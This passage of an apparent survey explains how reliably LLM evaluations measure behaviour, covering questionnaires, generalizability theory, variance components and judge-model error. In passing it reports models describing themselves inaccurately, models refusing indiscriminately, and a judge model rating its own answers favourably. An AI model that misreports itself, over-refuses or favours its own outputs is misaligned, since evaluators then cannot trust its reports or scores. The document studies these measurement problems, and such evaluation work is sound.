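
Contreras argues that his results weaken the first explanation, because his items described things that models do and still failed to predict behaviour. But he kept the human format of rating one's agreement with statements, and his scales mixed the trait with response bias. A scale that partly measures how readily a model agrees is likely to predict behaviour badly, however relevant its items are. His study shows that changing the subject of the questions isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out the questionnaire format as a cause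 of the failure.

Questionnaires may also make models look more consistent by revealing what they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities those models gave to 520 possible replies to real user queries. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values and personality traits.

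Two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities was only about 0.30. Within a model, items about the same trait or value received similar answers in the questionnaires, but this consistency disappeared in the reply probabilities. When Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, the answers became less consistent. This suggests that some of the consistency comes from recognising what a group of items is about.

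People's questionnaire answers did predict which of the replies they identified with, so the two methods are related to some extent. However, all the replies were written in advance, and the probability a model gives to such a reply only indirectly measures what it would write itself.

Questions about specific behaviour predict what a model does better than Big Five scores do, at least within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), 11 models answered questions about what they intended to do in a particular task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then did the task in the same conversation. Across three tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40, which is similar to results from people. For the Big Five traits that correlated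 best with behaviour in these tasks, it was only 0.06 to 0.07.

However, the models could see their earlier answers and may have acted to match them. When the task took place in a separate conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. It also remained in a fourth task, on implicit bias, but in the wrong direction: the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices were. These correlations come from running each model under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts, so they show whether a model's answers and behaviour change together when the conditions change. They don't show whether a questionnaire can rank different models.

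The second explanation, that models have no stable traits, is also incomplete. In Contreras's study, human and judge ratings of Guardedness correlated at 0.63 across models, although the people rated only about an eighth of the responses. The models therefore differed in how cautiously they behaved, consistently enough for two independent groups of raters to detect the difference, but self-report did not detect it. Twenty prompts are too few to show that these differences hold in every situation, but they do suggest that models have some stable tendencies that their questionnaire answers don't reveal. For Guardedness, at least, rating samples of behaviour is a better method than improving the wording of a questionnaire.

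### Internal consistency on safety scales

Internal consistency figures for safety tests are scarce. The closest example is guardedness, which covers caution and excessive refusal. Its alpha was 0.94, but its correlation with human ratings was −0.14, so a high alpha can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as one of the most guarded models.

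Developers concerned with safety may want to know how readily a model takes risks, but Meyer and colleagues found more response bias on risk instruments than on personality scales (an average of 0.51 compared with 0.30). They suggest this may be because the training data contain more about personality tests. Given the larger bias, a high alpha on a risk questionnaire whose items are all keyed in the same direction is especially weak evidence that models differ in their attitudes to risk.

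An evaluator could also calculate alpha for a behavioural test, treating each harmful request as an item and each model as a respondent. If every request is harmful, though, all the items are keyed in the same direction. A model that refuses everything then gets a perfect safety score, and alpha may be high just because some models refuse more readily than others. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous provides reverse-keyed items, because refusing them counts against the model. The evaluator can then tell a model that recognises harm from one that refuses indiscriminately.

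A judge model's bias against one model's style can also raise alpha, because giving all of that model's responses lower scores makes the items vary together.

A safety test that covers several behaviours can have a low alpha even if it measures each one accurately. For example, models that refuse to help with hacking may still reproduce copyrighted text. The average score can still show how often a model gives harmful answers to that mix of requests, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of a single safety trait. Separate scores for each kind of harm would be more informative.

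## How can the error be divided among its sources?

Retesting with the same prompt can give a very different reliability figure from retesting with a new one, even for the same trait test, and neither figure shows how much error comes from each source. With generalizability theory, an evaluator can estimate the error from all the sources together, using one set of scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first article on the theory in 1963 and a full account in 1972. Researchers who apply it to language models usually follow Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook.

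*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the theory with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each talked to the same 20 survivors, and two raters scored every interview for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interviewers got different information from particular survivors, which added 1.82, while the raters' disagreements about particular survivors added only 0.27. Another 1.58 remained unexplained.

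With one interviewer and one rater, the reliability was 0.33. Adding raters could have raised it to at most 1.84 ÷ (1.84 + 1.82) = 0.50, because the single interviewer's error would have remained. With two interviewers and two raters, the reliability was 0.56.

### Choosing what to generalise to

The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, which here is usually the model. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt, the item, the run or the judge.

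Cronbach and his colleagues describe a score as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". The evaluator therefore has to say which other prompts or judges would have been just as acceptable. A model's average score over all acceptable conditions is its universe score, which replaces the true score of classical test theory.

Researchers can reasonably choose different sets of conditions. Brennan's 1992 teaching module *Generalizability Theory* describes one researcher who accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters and another who wants high school teachers. The first researcher's reliability figures may be of little use to the second.

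The design determines which effects the evaluator can separate. In a crossed design, every model answers every prompt, while in a nested design, each model or item has its own prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a nested design, in which each test item has its own reworded versions. No wording appears with more than one item, so the researchers can't separate a wording's general effect from its effect on one item. When answers are random, their prompt component also includes the variation between runs, so they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

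Brennan recommends a crossed design for the initial study. Researchers can use its results to predict the reliability of a later nested design, but a nested study can't provide all the variance components needed to predict the reliability of a crossed one.

### An equation for prompts and repeated runs

Suppose every model answers every prompt several times. As with reworded questions, each score is a sum of five parts:

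score = overall average + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + run

If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a single score. Each of these variances is called a variance component. The components in this table are invented and total 1.25.

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.40 | Differences between models, averaged over all acceptable prompts |
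| Prompt | 0.05 | Shifts that all the models share |
| Model × prompt | 0.20 | Effects of a prompt on particular models, which can change the ranking |
| Run | 0.60 | Differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt |

The evaluator needs at least two runs of every model with every prompt to separate the last two components. With a single run of each, the evaluator can estimate only their sum, 0.80, and can't tell how much more runs would help, because they would reduce the error from run variance but not from the interaction. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has the same limitation. Several language models each scored the same texts, and the residual combines random noise with consistent differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

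### Reliability for rankings and for absolute scores

When all the models answer the same prompts, a shift they share doesn't affect the ranking. The generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability for ranking models, therefore leaves out the prompt component. For P prompts with R runs each,

ranking reliability = model ÷ (model + (model × prompt) ÷ P + run ÷ (P × R))

Here "model × prompt" is the name of a component, not a multiplication. When a developer compares a score with a fixed limit, the right coefficient is the index of dependability, which also includes prompt ÷ P in the error. A decision study uses the components to predict the precision of a planned design. The table is a small example.

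| Design | Answers per model | Ranking reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 prompt, 10 runs | 10 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 5 prompts, 2 runs each | 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With one prompt and ten runs, the run variance falls to 0.06 but the interaction variance stays at 0.20, so the ranking reliability is 0.40 ÷ 0.66, or 0.61. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.67. Five prompts with two runs each reduce the run variance to 0.06 and the interaction variance to 0.04, so the reliability is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80.

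Suppose the evaluator uses one prompt for ten runs, then repeats the whole test with the same prompt. The interaction is the same in both tests, so it raises the retest correlation just as a real difference between models would. The expected correlation is (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.06), or 0.91, but the scores' reliability for ranking the models across all acceptable prompts is only 0.61.

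If the models answer different prompts, the lower absolute coefficient applies to rankings too. In this example it is only slightly lower because the prompt component is small.

Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (2003) advises reporting error variances alongside the coefficients. With five prompts and two runs each, the standard error for ranking is √0.10, or 0.32 points, compared with a standard deviation between models of √0.40, or 0.63 points.

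### Estimating the components

The older method uses mean squares, which are measures of spread from the analysis of variance. Suppose 20 models answer five prompts twice each. To get the mean square for models, the evaluator averages the scores of each model's ten answers, calculates the variance of the 20 averages and multiplies it by ten. The result includes some noise, because the averages would differ a little even if the models were identical. The evaluator removes this noise by subtracting the mean square for the interaction between models and prompts.

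| Source | Expected mean square | Observed | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | run + 2 × interaction + 10 × model | 5.00 | (5.00 − 1.00) ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Prompt | run + 2 × interaction + 40 × prompt | 3.00 | (3.00 − 1.00) ÷ 40 = 0.05 |
| Model × prompt | run + 2 × interaction | 1.00 | (1.00 − 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.20 |
| Run | run | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most researchers now use a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that estimates all the components at once. In the R package lme4, the formula for this design is `score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|prompt) + (1|model:prompt)`. The usual fitting method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which gives the same results as mean squares when every combination of model and prompt has the same number of answers and none of the mean-square estimates is negative.

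The mixed-effects model has the advantage of also working when some answers are missing, which is common because language models refuse some items and give unreadable answers to others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) tested this by deleting 3% of a set of simulated ratings at random, and no component changed by more than 0.001. The test doesn't cover real refusals, which are not random.

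A variance component estimated from mean squares can be negative, although a true variance cannot. If the mean square for models had been 0.80 instead of 5.00, the estimate would be (0.80 − 1.00) ÷ 10, or −0.02. The true component may be small and the estimate low by chance. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, a guide to statistical software, also mentions outliers as a cause, and Shavelson and Webb add that the equation may be wrong for the data.

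The usual remedy is to replace the negative value with zero. Cronbach and his colleagues recommended carrying that zero into any later calculation that uses the component. Replacing negative values makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises some estimates and lowers none. REML software also keeps variances from going below zero, an approach that Thompson (1962) proposed in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*. An estimate of zero doesn't show that the models are all alike, because the study may have been too small to detect their differences.

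Bayesian methods avoid the problem by giving a range of plausible values, none of them negative. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates its coefficients from such ranges, so the published intervals reflect the uncertainty in every component.

Shavelson and Webb call unstable estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The stability of a ranking coefficient depends most on the number of models. In the invented study of 20 models, the coefficient is 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.91 if effects are normally distributed. With five models and the same mean squares, the interval would be 0.25 to 0.98.

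Adding facets makes the problem worse. A crossed study of models, prompts and judges has seven components, plus one for runs if answers are repeated. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) needed 15 components for a study of automated essay scoring with three facets. The evaluator has to estimate all the components from the same limited data, and the estimate for the object of measurement tends to be among the least stable.

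### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions only about those conditions. Kishore's tutorial shows how much this choice can change a coefficient. Its data are simulated, so its numbers illustrate the method rather than describe real models.

In the tutorial, the objects of measurement are 120 requests written by learners of English, and the language models are judges. Three judges rate the appropriateness of each request five times under each of four versions of the prompt, which gives 7,200 ratings. For a single judge and prompt, the five runs agree closely (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). But the reliability of one rating is only 0.74 if the ranking of the requests should also hold for other judges and prompts.

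The coefficient of 0.93 comes from a study with one fixed prompt and one fixed judge. Any effect specific to that prompt and judge repeats on every run, so it counts as signal. Counting it as error instead lowers the coefficient to 0.74 for the same ratings.

Treating a facet as fixed can be legitimate. Averaged over the four prompts and three judges, with one run each, the ratings have a reliability of 0.93 if the judges are treated as random and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed. Kishore accepts the higher figure if the claim is limited to this particular panel's judgements. Similarly, a company whose assistant always runs with one system prompt can treat that prompt as fixed. The maker of a public leaderboard usually can't, because its readers will use the models with their own prompts.

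Fixing a facet can also make a narrow study look better than a broad one. In the example with 20 models, one fixed prompt with ten runs gives a coefficient of 0.91, while five random prompts with two runs each give 0.80 for the same number of answers. Someone who compared only the coefficients would choose the first design, even though its scores predict the models' behavior with other prompts less well.

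In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025) found a similar difference in real data. Two raters scored 419 pupils' texts on eight scales. The absolute reliability was 0.89 with the scales treated as random and 0.95 with them fixed. The researchers warn against fixing a facet just to raise the coefficient. At least one facet has to stay random, because fixing them all leaves no error by definition.

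Neither choice corrects a bias that all the conditions share. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all three simulated judges. Increasing length by one standard deviation raised their scores by 0.23 points relative to human raters' scores, and the calculation treated this as a real difference between the requests.

### A safety test with five models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras applied generalizability theory to the study's safety scores. Models were the object of measurement, and both the scaffolds (the programs that call the model) and the benchmarks were random facets. The main analysis excluded Gemini 3 Pro because it lacked results on the sycophancy benchmark. The remaining data were 80 percentages, one for each combination of five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks.

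When scores were averaged over all scaffolds and benchmarks, the ranking coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, so a model's safety relative to the others depended heavily on the benchmark.

The estimated variance between models was 0.00069, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A coefficient of 0.251 implies an error variance about three times as large, or a standard error of about 4.5 points for each model's average. The difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 6.4 points. Four of the five models had overall safety rates between 66.8% and 70.5%, too close together to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 80.5%, 10 points above the next highest, but this larger gap is still less than two standard errors.

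Gringras calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficient each time. About a third of these samples leave out Opus 4.6, and the other four models hardly differ on average. This probably explains much of the interval's width. Every sample contained the same four benchmarks, so the interval doesn't show how much the coefficient might change with different benchmarks.

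The estimate also depended on how Gringras analysed the data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. A REML analysis that included Gemini's available results gave 0.37. The intervals for all three estimates included zero and reached at least 0.75.

These results cover only five models, which is too few to tell whether a combined safety score is reliable. Gringras concludes that the evidence doesn't support using a single combined score to decide whether to deploy a model. This is reasonable, because that use would require evidence that the score is reliable. A larger design with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks has a predicted coefficient of 0.51, but that prediction uses the same uncertain components.

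Even with five models, the study can detect a large difference between two specific models on one benchmark, because each percentage comes from several hundred answers on average. It can't establish how well the average over benchmarks would rank models in general.

### Are different safety benchmarks samples of one trait?

Treating the benchmarks as random assumes that they are samples from a larger set of interchangeable safety tests. Gringras's four benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, which don't seem interchangeable. A model that refuses very readily may avoid biased answers but do badly on unnecessary refusals, and an evaluator would want to know about both.

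If the benchmarks measure different traits, most of what the calculation counts as error is information about the models. For example, a model may resist flattery but repeat misconceptions, and averaging would hide that real difference. Treating the benchmarks as fixed would raise the coefficient, since the interaction would then count as signal. But the result would describe only the average over these four benchmarks, which may not be meaningful.

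Huebner and colleagues describe an alternative, multivariate generalizability theory. It gives each fixed condition its own variance components and estimates how strongly the universe scores correlate between conditions, after correcting for measurement error. Some pairs of their eight writing scales correlated at 0.95 or more, so the scales in each pair ranked the pupils almost identically. One scale correlated at only 0.57 to 0.65 with the others, which suggests it measured something partly different.

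The same method could keep each safety benchmark separate while treating its items as a random sample. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does something similar: it has two fixed types of writing task and treats the tasks within each type as a random sample. The higher the correlations between safety benchmarks, the stronger the case for combining their scores rather than reporting them separately.

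Five models are also too few to answer this question. If two benchmarks correlated at 0.80 across five models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99. Capability researchers have far more data. *AI Cartography* (2026) analysed leaderboard results from more than 4,000 models. Until there is comparable evidence for safety benchmarks, it is better to report a separate score for each.

### What yes-or-no scores do to the assumptions

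The calculations assume that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning the evaluator has no reason in advance to expect a particular prompt to raise or lower the scores. Paraphrases with the same content and answer format can meet this condition. *Knowledge without Wisdom* applies the assumption more loosely by treating a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates looking up documents as samples of commonly used strategies. Asking the model to reason first may change the task, so the average over these prompts depends on which strategies the researchers included.

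A few prompts, even suitable ones, are not enough for a precise estimate. With four prompts, Kishore estimates the prompt component at 0.053, but the 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, checked by two experts. Near-identical paraphrases make the effect of wording look too small, while paraphrases that change the scoring criteria make it look too large.

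The effects should also be independent. Two models from one family may share training data and respond to a prompt in the same way, so they provide less information than two unrelated models. A study of 20 models from three companies may therefore be less precise than a study of 20 unrelated models. *AI Cartography* includes a model's architecture and the contributor who submitted the model as separate sources of variation.

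Finally, the usual intervals assume that the random variation is about the same for every model and prompt. Yes-or-no scores violate this assumption because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the probability p of a refusal. The variance is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and 0.0475 for one that refuses 95% of the time. A single run component averages over these variances and may fit neither model well.

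The limits at 0% and 100% can also create an interaction between model and prompt. Suppose a new prompt raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 for every model, where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) and p is the refusal rate. A model that refused 50% of the time now refuses 73% of the time, while a model that refused 95% now refuses 98%. In percentages, the effects are 23 points and 3 points, so the calculation counts part of the difference as an interaction even though the effects on the log-odds are equal.

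A logistic mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating the components on the log-odds scale. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the reliability on that scale idealized because it leaves out the randomness of individual yes-or-no answers. If the published score is a percentage, its reliability should also be calculated on the percentage scale.

The same chapter warns that a high overall coefficient can hide poor precision among the best models. Once every leading model passes almost every item, the test can't separate them, even if it still separates them clearly from weaker models. A safety test on which all the current models refuse nearly every request has the same problem.

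Yes-or-no scores also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Brennan, Harris and Hanson (1987), in *The Bootstrap and Other Procedures*, repeatedly drew samples of 200 people and 20 right-or-wrong items from a large licensing test. The true standard error of the residual component was 0.0118, but the standard formula never gave more than 0.0052 in 1,000 samples. For the component measuring differences between people, bootstrapping people alone gave an average standard error of 0.0016, when the true value was 0.0021. The jackknife, which recalculates the components with each part of the data left out in turn, was close to the correct standard errors on average, but its results varied more from sample to sample.

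## Which sources are largest, and where should an evaluator spend the budget?

Two studies from 2026 broke down the error in judged scores by source and got different results, which can both be right because the researchers varied different things and divided up different variances. In one, the choice of judge model contributed the most error. Most of the variation in the other came from differences between conversations, and the judge contributed much less.

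### A safety test with three judges

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 of its prompts, and Messing treated each of the 141 usable responses as one item. Three judge models labelled every response safe or unsafe under five wordings of the grading instructions, with eight repeats. The safe rate was 94%, so most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline responses.

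The table divides up the variance of the average score. The responses never changed, so "prompt" means the wording of the judge's instructions, and "repeat" means another grading of the same response.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt | under 0.5% |
| Repeated grading | under 0.5% |

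The three components that involve the judge add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for the high share. Still, three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ in severity.

These shares describe the error left after averaging over three judges and five wordings. An evaluator who uses one judge and one wording has three times the judge variance and fifteen times the prompt × judge variance. In that common design, the prompt × judge interaction would make up nearly half of the error, even though the wording hardly matters on average. A new wording evidently makes some judges stricter and others more lenient.

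The same arithmetic gives the expected effect of each kind of extra grading. The first three rows are approximate because they use the published shares and leave out the smaller components. The last row is Messing's own projection.

| Change from one judge and one wording | Gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many items | 3× | under 10% lower |
| Three wordings | 3× | about 20% lower |
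| Three judges | 3× | about 40% lower |
| Three wordings and three judges | 9× | 49% lower |

Running all five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and lower the standard error by only a further 5%. Messing also searched 360 candidate designs for improvements at no extra cost. The best used fewer items and more judges, and had a standard error 9% lower.

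### When the items matter most

The results were very different on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance of the average, and differences in which questions were hard for each model made up another 10.5%. The prompt components together contributed 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

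Messing had also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many models wrote longer replies, and the software cut them off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the wording because it changed the answer format, which equivalent prompts must share. A large prompt component may therefore reflect a fault in the software, so the evaluator should read some replies before paying for more wordings.

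Messing then compared three ways of using the same number of calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on the variance components. Asking each question once did better until the questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling. The plan used every question first and then added wordings, which roughly halved the error at the largest budgets.

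### Why more items can make an interval less trustworthy

Evaluators usually calculate a standard error from the spread of scores across items. Adding items shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce an error that every item shares, such as the severity of the only judge. The confidence interval therefore gets narrower around a score that may still be wrong.

Suppose scores on single items have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the choice of one judge and one wording typically moves the average 3 points away from the true average. The true average is the average over all acceptable judges, wordings and items.

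| Items | Calculated standard error | Typical error in fact | 95% intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 20% |

The same thing happened with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 of these contests under five wordings, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals from a single combination did reasonably well in samples of 100 contests. In samples of 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, while intervals that accounted for variation across judges and wordings contained it at least 95% of the time.

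An evaluator who uses one judge and one wording can't correct for the judge's errors afterwards. Zhu explains that the variance due to the judge can't be estimated separately from such data, because the judge's errors are mixed with the differences between responses.

Error bars based only on reruns of a fixed set of tasks leave out even more of the error. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work at a computer's command line, shows intervals of this kind, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring entries. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the harness (the program that runs the agent), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

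A developer can also exploit this kind of error by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing cites a case in which 27 private variants of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before launch. If one judge with one wording replaced the site's human voters, choosing the best of 27 variants would gain an expected 41 Elo points with a typical number of contests. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 7 points. A company could inflate its safety score in the same way by trying several judges and publishing the most flattering result.

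### Average scores and rankings need different figures

Messing's shares all describe error in an average score, which matters when a developer compares that score with a fixed limit. In a ranking, a judge's equal severity towards all models cancels out, and the important component is the model × judge interaction, which is how far a judge favours particular models.

Messing did not estimate that interaction. Each item was one model's response to one prompt, so any favouritism is mixed into the item × judge component. The 43.8% figure therefore doesn't show how much changing the judge would alter a ranking.

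Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did estimate it, using 350,000 gradings of general answer quality. Fourteen models, each with three prompt configurations, made up 42 systems. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5, three times each. With a single judge, the reliability for ranking can't exceed

model ÷ (model + (model × judge))

no matter how many questions the test has. This upper limit was 0.60 on the MT-Bench questions, 0.71 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.79 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

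The limits depend heavily on which judges are acceptable. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current ones, the limit rose to 0.80 on MT-Bench and to at least 0.83 on the other question sets.

Better grading instructions also helped. On the same MT-Bench questions, a reliability of 0.80 required 18 judges with a general rubric but 3 with the benchmark's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers. Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers raised the single-judge limit to 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so this method requires judging each pair in both orders.

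These figures may not apply to judgements of traits such as sycophancy, but they suggest that an evaluator should try a better judge and a clearer rubric before paying for a large panel.

### Why voice agents gave a different answer

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents, which handle spoken customer calls, in 213 simulated scenarios such as rebooking a flight. For four of the systems, they ran each scenario five times and graded every conversation three times with the same judge. For each system, they then split the variance of single scores by source. The table gives the range across the four systems for three of the judged measures.

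| Measure | Scenario | Conversation | Repeated grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to facts and policies | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Moving the conversation forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |

Across the judged measures, differences between conversations in the same scenario made up 40% to 80% of the variance, and differences between repeated gradings made up 5.5% to 37.5%. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect the agents' behaviour rather than measurement noise.

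That conclusion holds only for the judge's randomness. If the judge is too harsh, it is about equally harsh in all three gradings, so the table doesn't show it. Messing instead kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. Each design therefore left out the source that was largest in the other study. Both studies had the same judge grade repeatedly. The variation between those gradings was noticeable in single scores, but in Messing's data it made almost no difference to the average.

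The two studies also divided up different variances. *EVA-Bench* scored how well one system, GPT-Realtime-1.5, kept to facts and policies. Of the variance in single scores, 42% was between scenarios, 40% between conversations and 18% between gradings. Averaging over 213 scenarios, with five conversations per scenario and one grading per conversation, divides the scenario variance by 213 and the other two by 1,065. Scenarios then account for about 78% of the remaining error variance, conversations for 15% and gradings for 7%. New scenarios would therefore improve the average more than further conversations in the old ones, even though conversations are a major source of variation in single scores.

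*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, also separates the variation from rerunning the test from the variation from regrading it. Across three complete reruns, success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When one fixed set of transcripts was graded three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats are too few to show which source is larger, but both are small. Again, the figures don't measure the effect of changing the judge.

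### Giving each judge a share of the responses

If judges differ in severity, an evaluator can have several judges grade every response, but this multiplies the number of gradings. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning responses to judges in rotation instead, so that each response gets one grading and each judge grades an equal share.

In this invented example, Judge A scores 0.6 points below the average of a three-judge panel, Judge B 0.1 above and Judge C 0.5 above.

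| Response | Panel's average score | Assigned judge | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | A | 7.4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | B | 5.1 |
| 3 | 7.0 | C | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | A | 8.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | B | 6.1 |
| 6 | 7.0 | C | 7.5 |
| Average | 7.0 | | 7.0 |

Judge A alone would have given an average of 6.4, and Judge C alone 7.5. The full panel would also have given 7.0, but would have needed 18 gradings instead of 6. Choosing a judge at random for each response is less reliable. If random selection assigned four responses to Judge A and two to Judge B, the average would be about 6.6.

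Zhu and colleagues tested the method with five models that both answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and judged the answers. With a single judge, three different models came first, depending on which model judged. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, tied for first when it graded itself, although the whole panel ranked it last. The rotation also reduces the effect of such favouritism, because the deviations that cancel are specific to each model.

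The researchers then drew 5,000 samples of their data for each method, with five gradings per question. The table shows how often the top model in a sample differed from the panel's top model on the full data.

| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | 33% |
| All five judges on one response | 27% |
| Five responses, judges in rotation | 20% |

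The rotation did better than the full panel because it spread the gradings over five responses to each question, which also averaged out some of the random variation between responses. But this comparison counts only the cost of grading, and five long simulated calls cost far more to produce than five short chat replies. When responses cost much more than gradings, it makes more sense to have every judge grade each response.

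On a second test, which simulates mental health support, using a single judge changed the top-ranked model in 20% of the samples. The other three methods never changed it, so simple random assignment would have been enough.

The rotation cancels only each judge's average deviation from the panel. If Judge A is harsh only on medical questions and happens to grade most of them, some error remains. Shuffling the questions first makes this less likely. A bias that the whole panel shares also remains, since the panel's average serves as the truth. Zhu and colleagues tried only five judges, and their calculation assumes all judges cost the same.

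The method also cannot measure how much judges disagree about the same response, because each response is graded only once. It is therefore better suited to the main test than to the pilot.

### What should the score describe?

Before designing a pilot, the evaluator has to decide which conditions the score should cover. This choice is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which describes all similar questions. The earlier example involved the same choice, between the 50 flattery items and all possible items. The two kinds of accuracy have different intervals, and two models can differ significantly on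 the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set.

The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which include the logistic mixed-effects model. In simulations and in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, these models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The mixed models require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

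They also show whether to add questions or reruns. A summary of the work, NIST's *New Report*, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On a task about reading simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On a task about logical fallacies, the questions were closer in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. Adding questions would therefore help more on the first task, and adding reruns would help more on the second.

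All three benchmarks have answer keys. An evaluator who grades free responses with judge models has to add components for the judge and its instructions.

### A small pilot and a planned design

Messing recommends a small crossed pilot that varies whatever could vary in the real test. In Messing's applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, and a pilot one-eighth the size of a full study led to the same general advice.

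In a pilot for a sycophancy test, six models could answer 30 items twice each, for 360 responses. Four judges could then grade each response under two wordings of the rubric, for 2,880 gradings. With two responses per item, an evaluator can separate random variation between responses from differences between items. If the main test will include paraphrased items, the pilot needs them too. Two wordings of each item are enough to reveal a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If the wording turns out to matter, Kishore's advice to use six to ten paraphrases applies.

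With only six models, the pilot can't give a dependable reliability coefficient, but the error in points is easier to estimate. In Anand's much larger study, the uncertainty was about 7% for the smallest detectable difference between two systems and over 100% for the variance between systems. Even so, with six models and four judges, the true standard deviation of the model × judge interaction could easily be 25% lower or 50% higher than the estimate.

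The evaluator should also check that each repeated call produces a new reply. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first copies, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier replies. This would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent, but recording each reply's ID exposed the problem.

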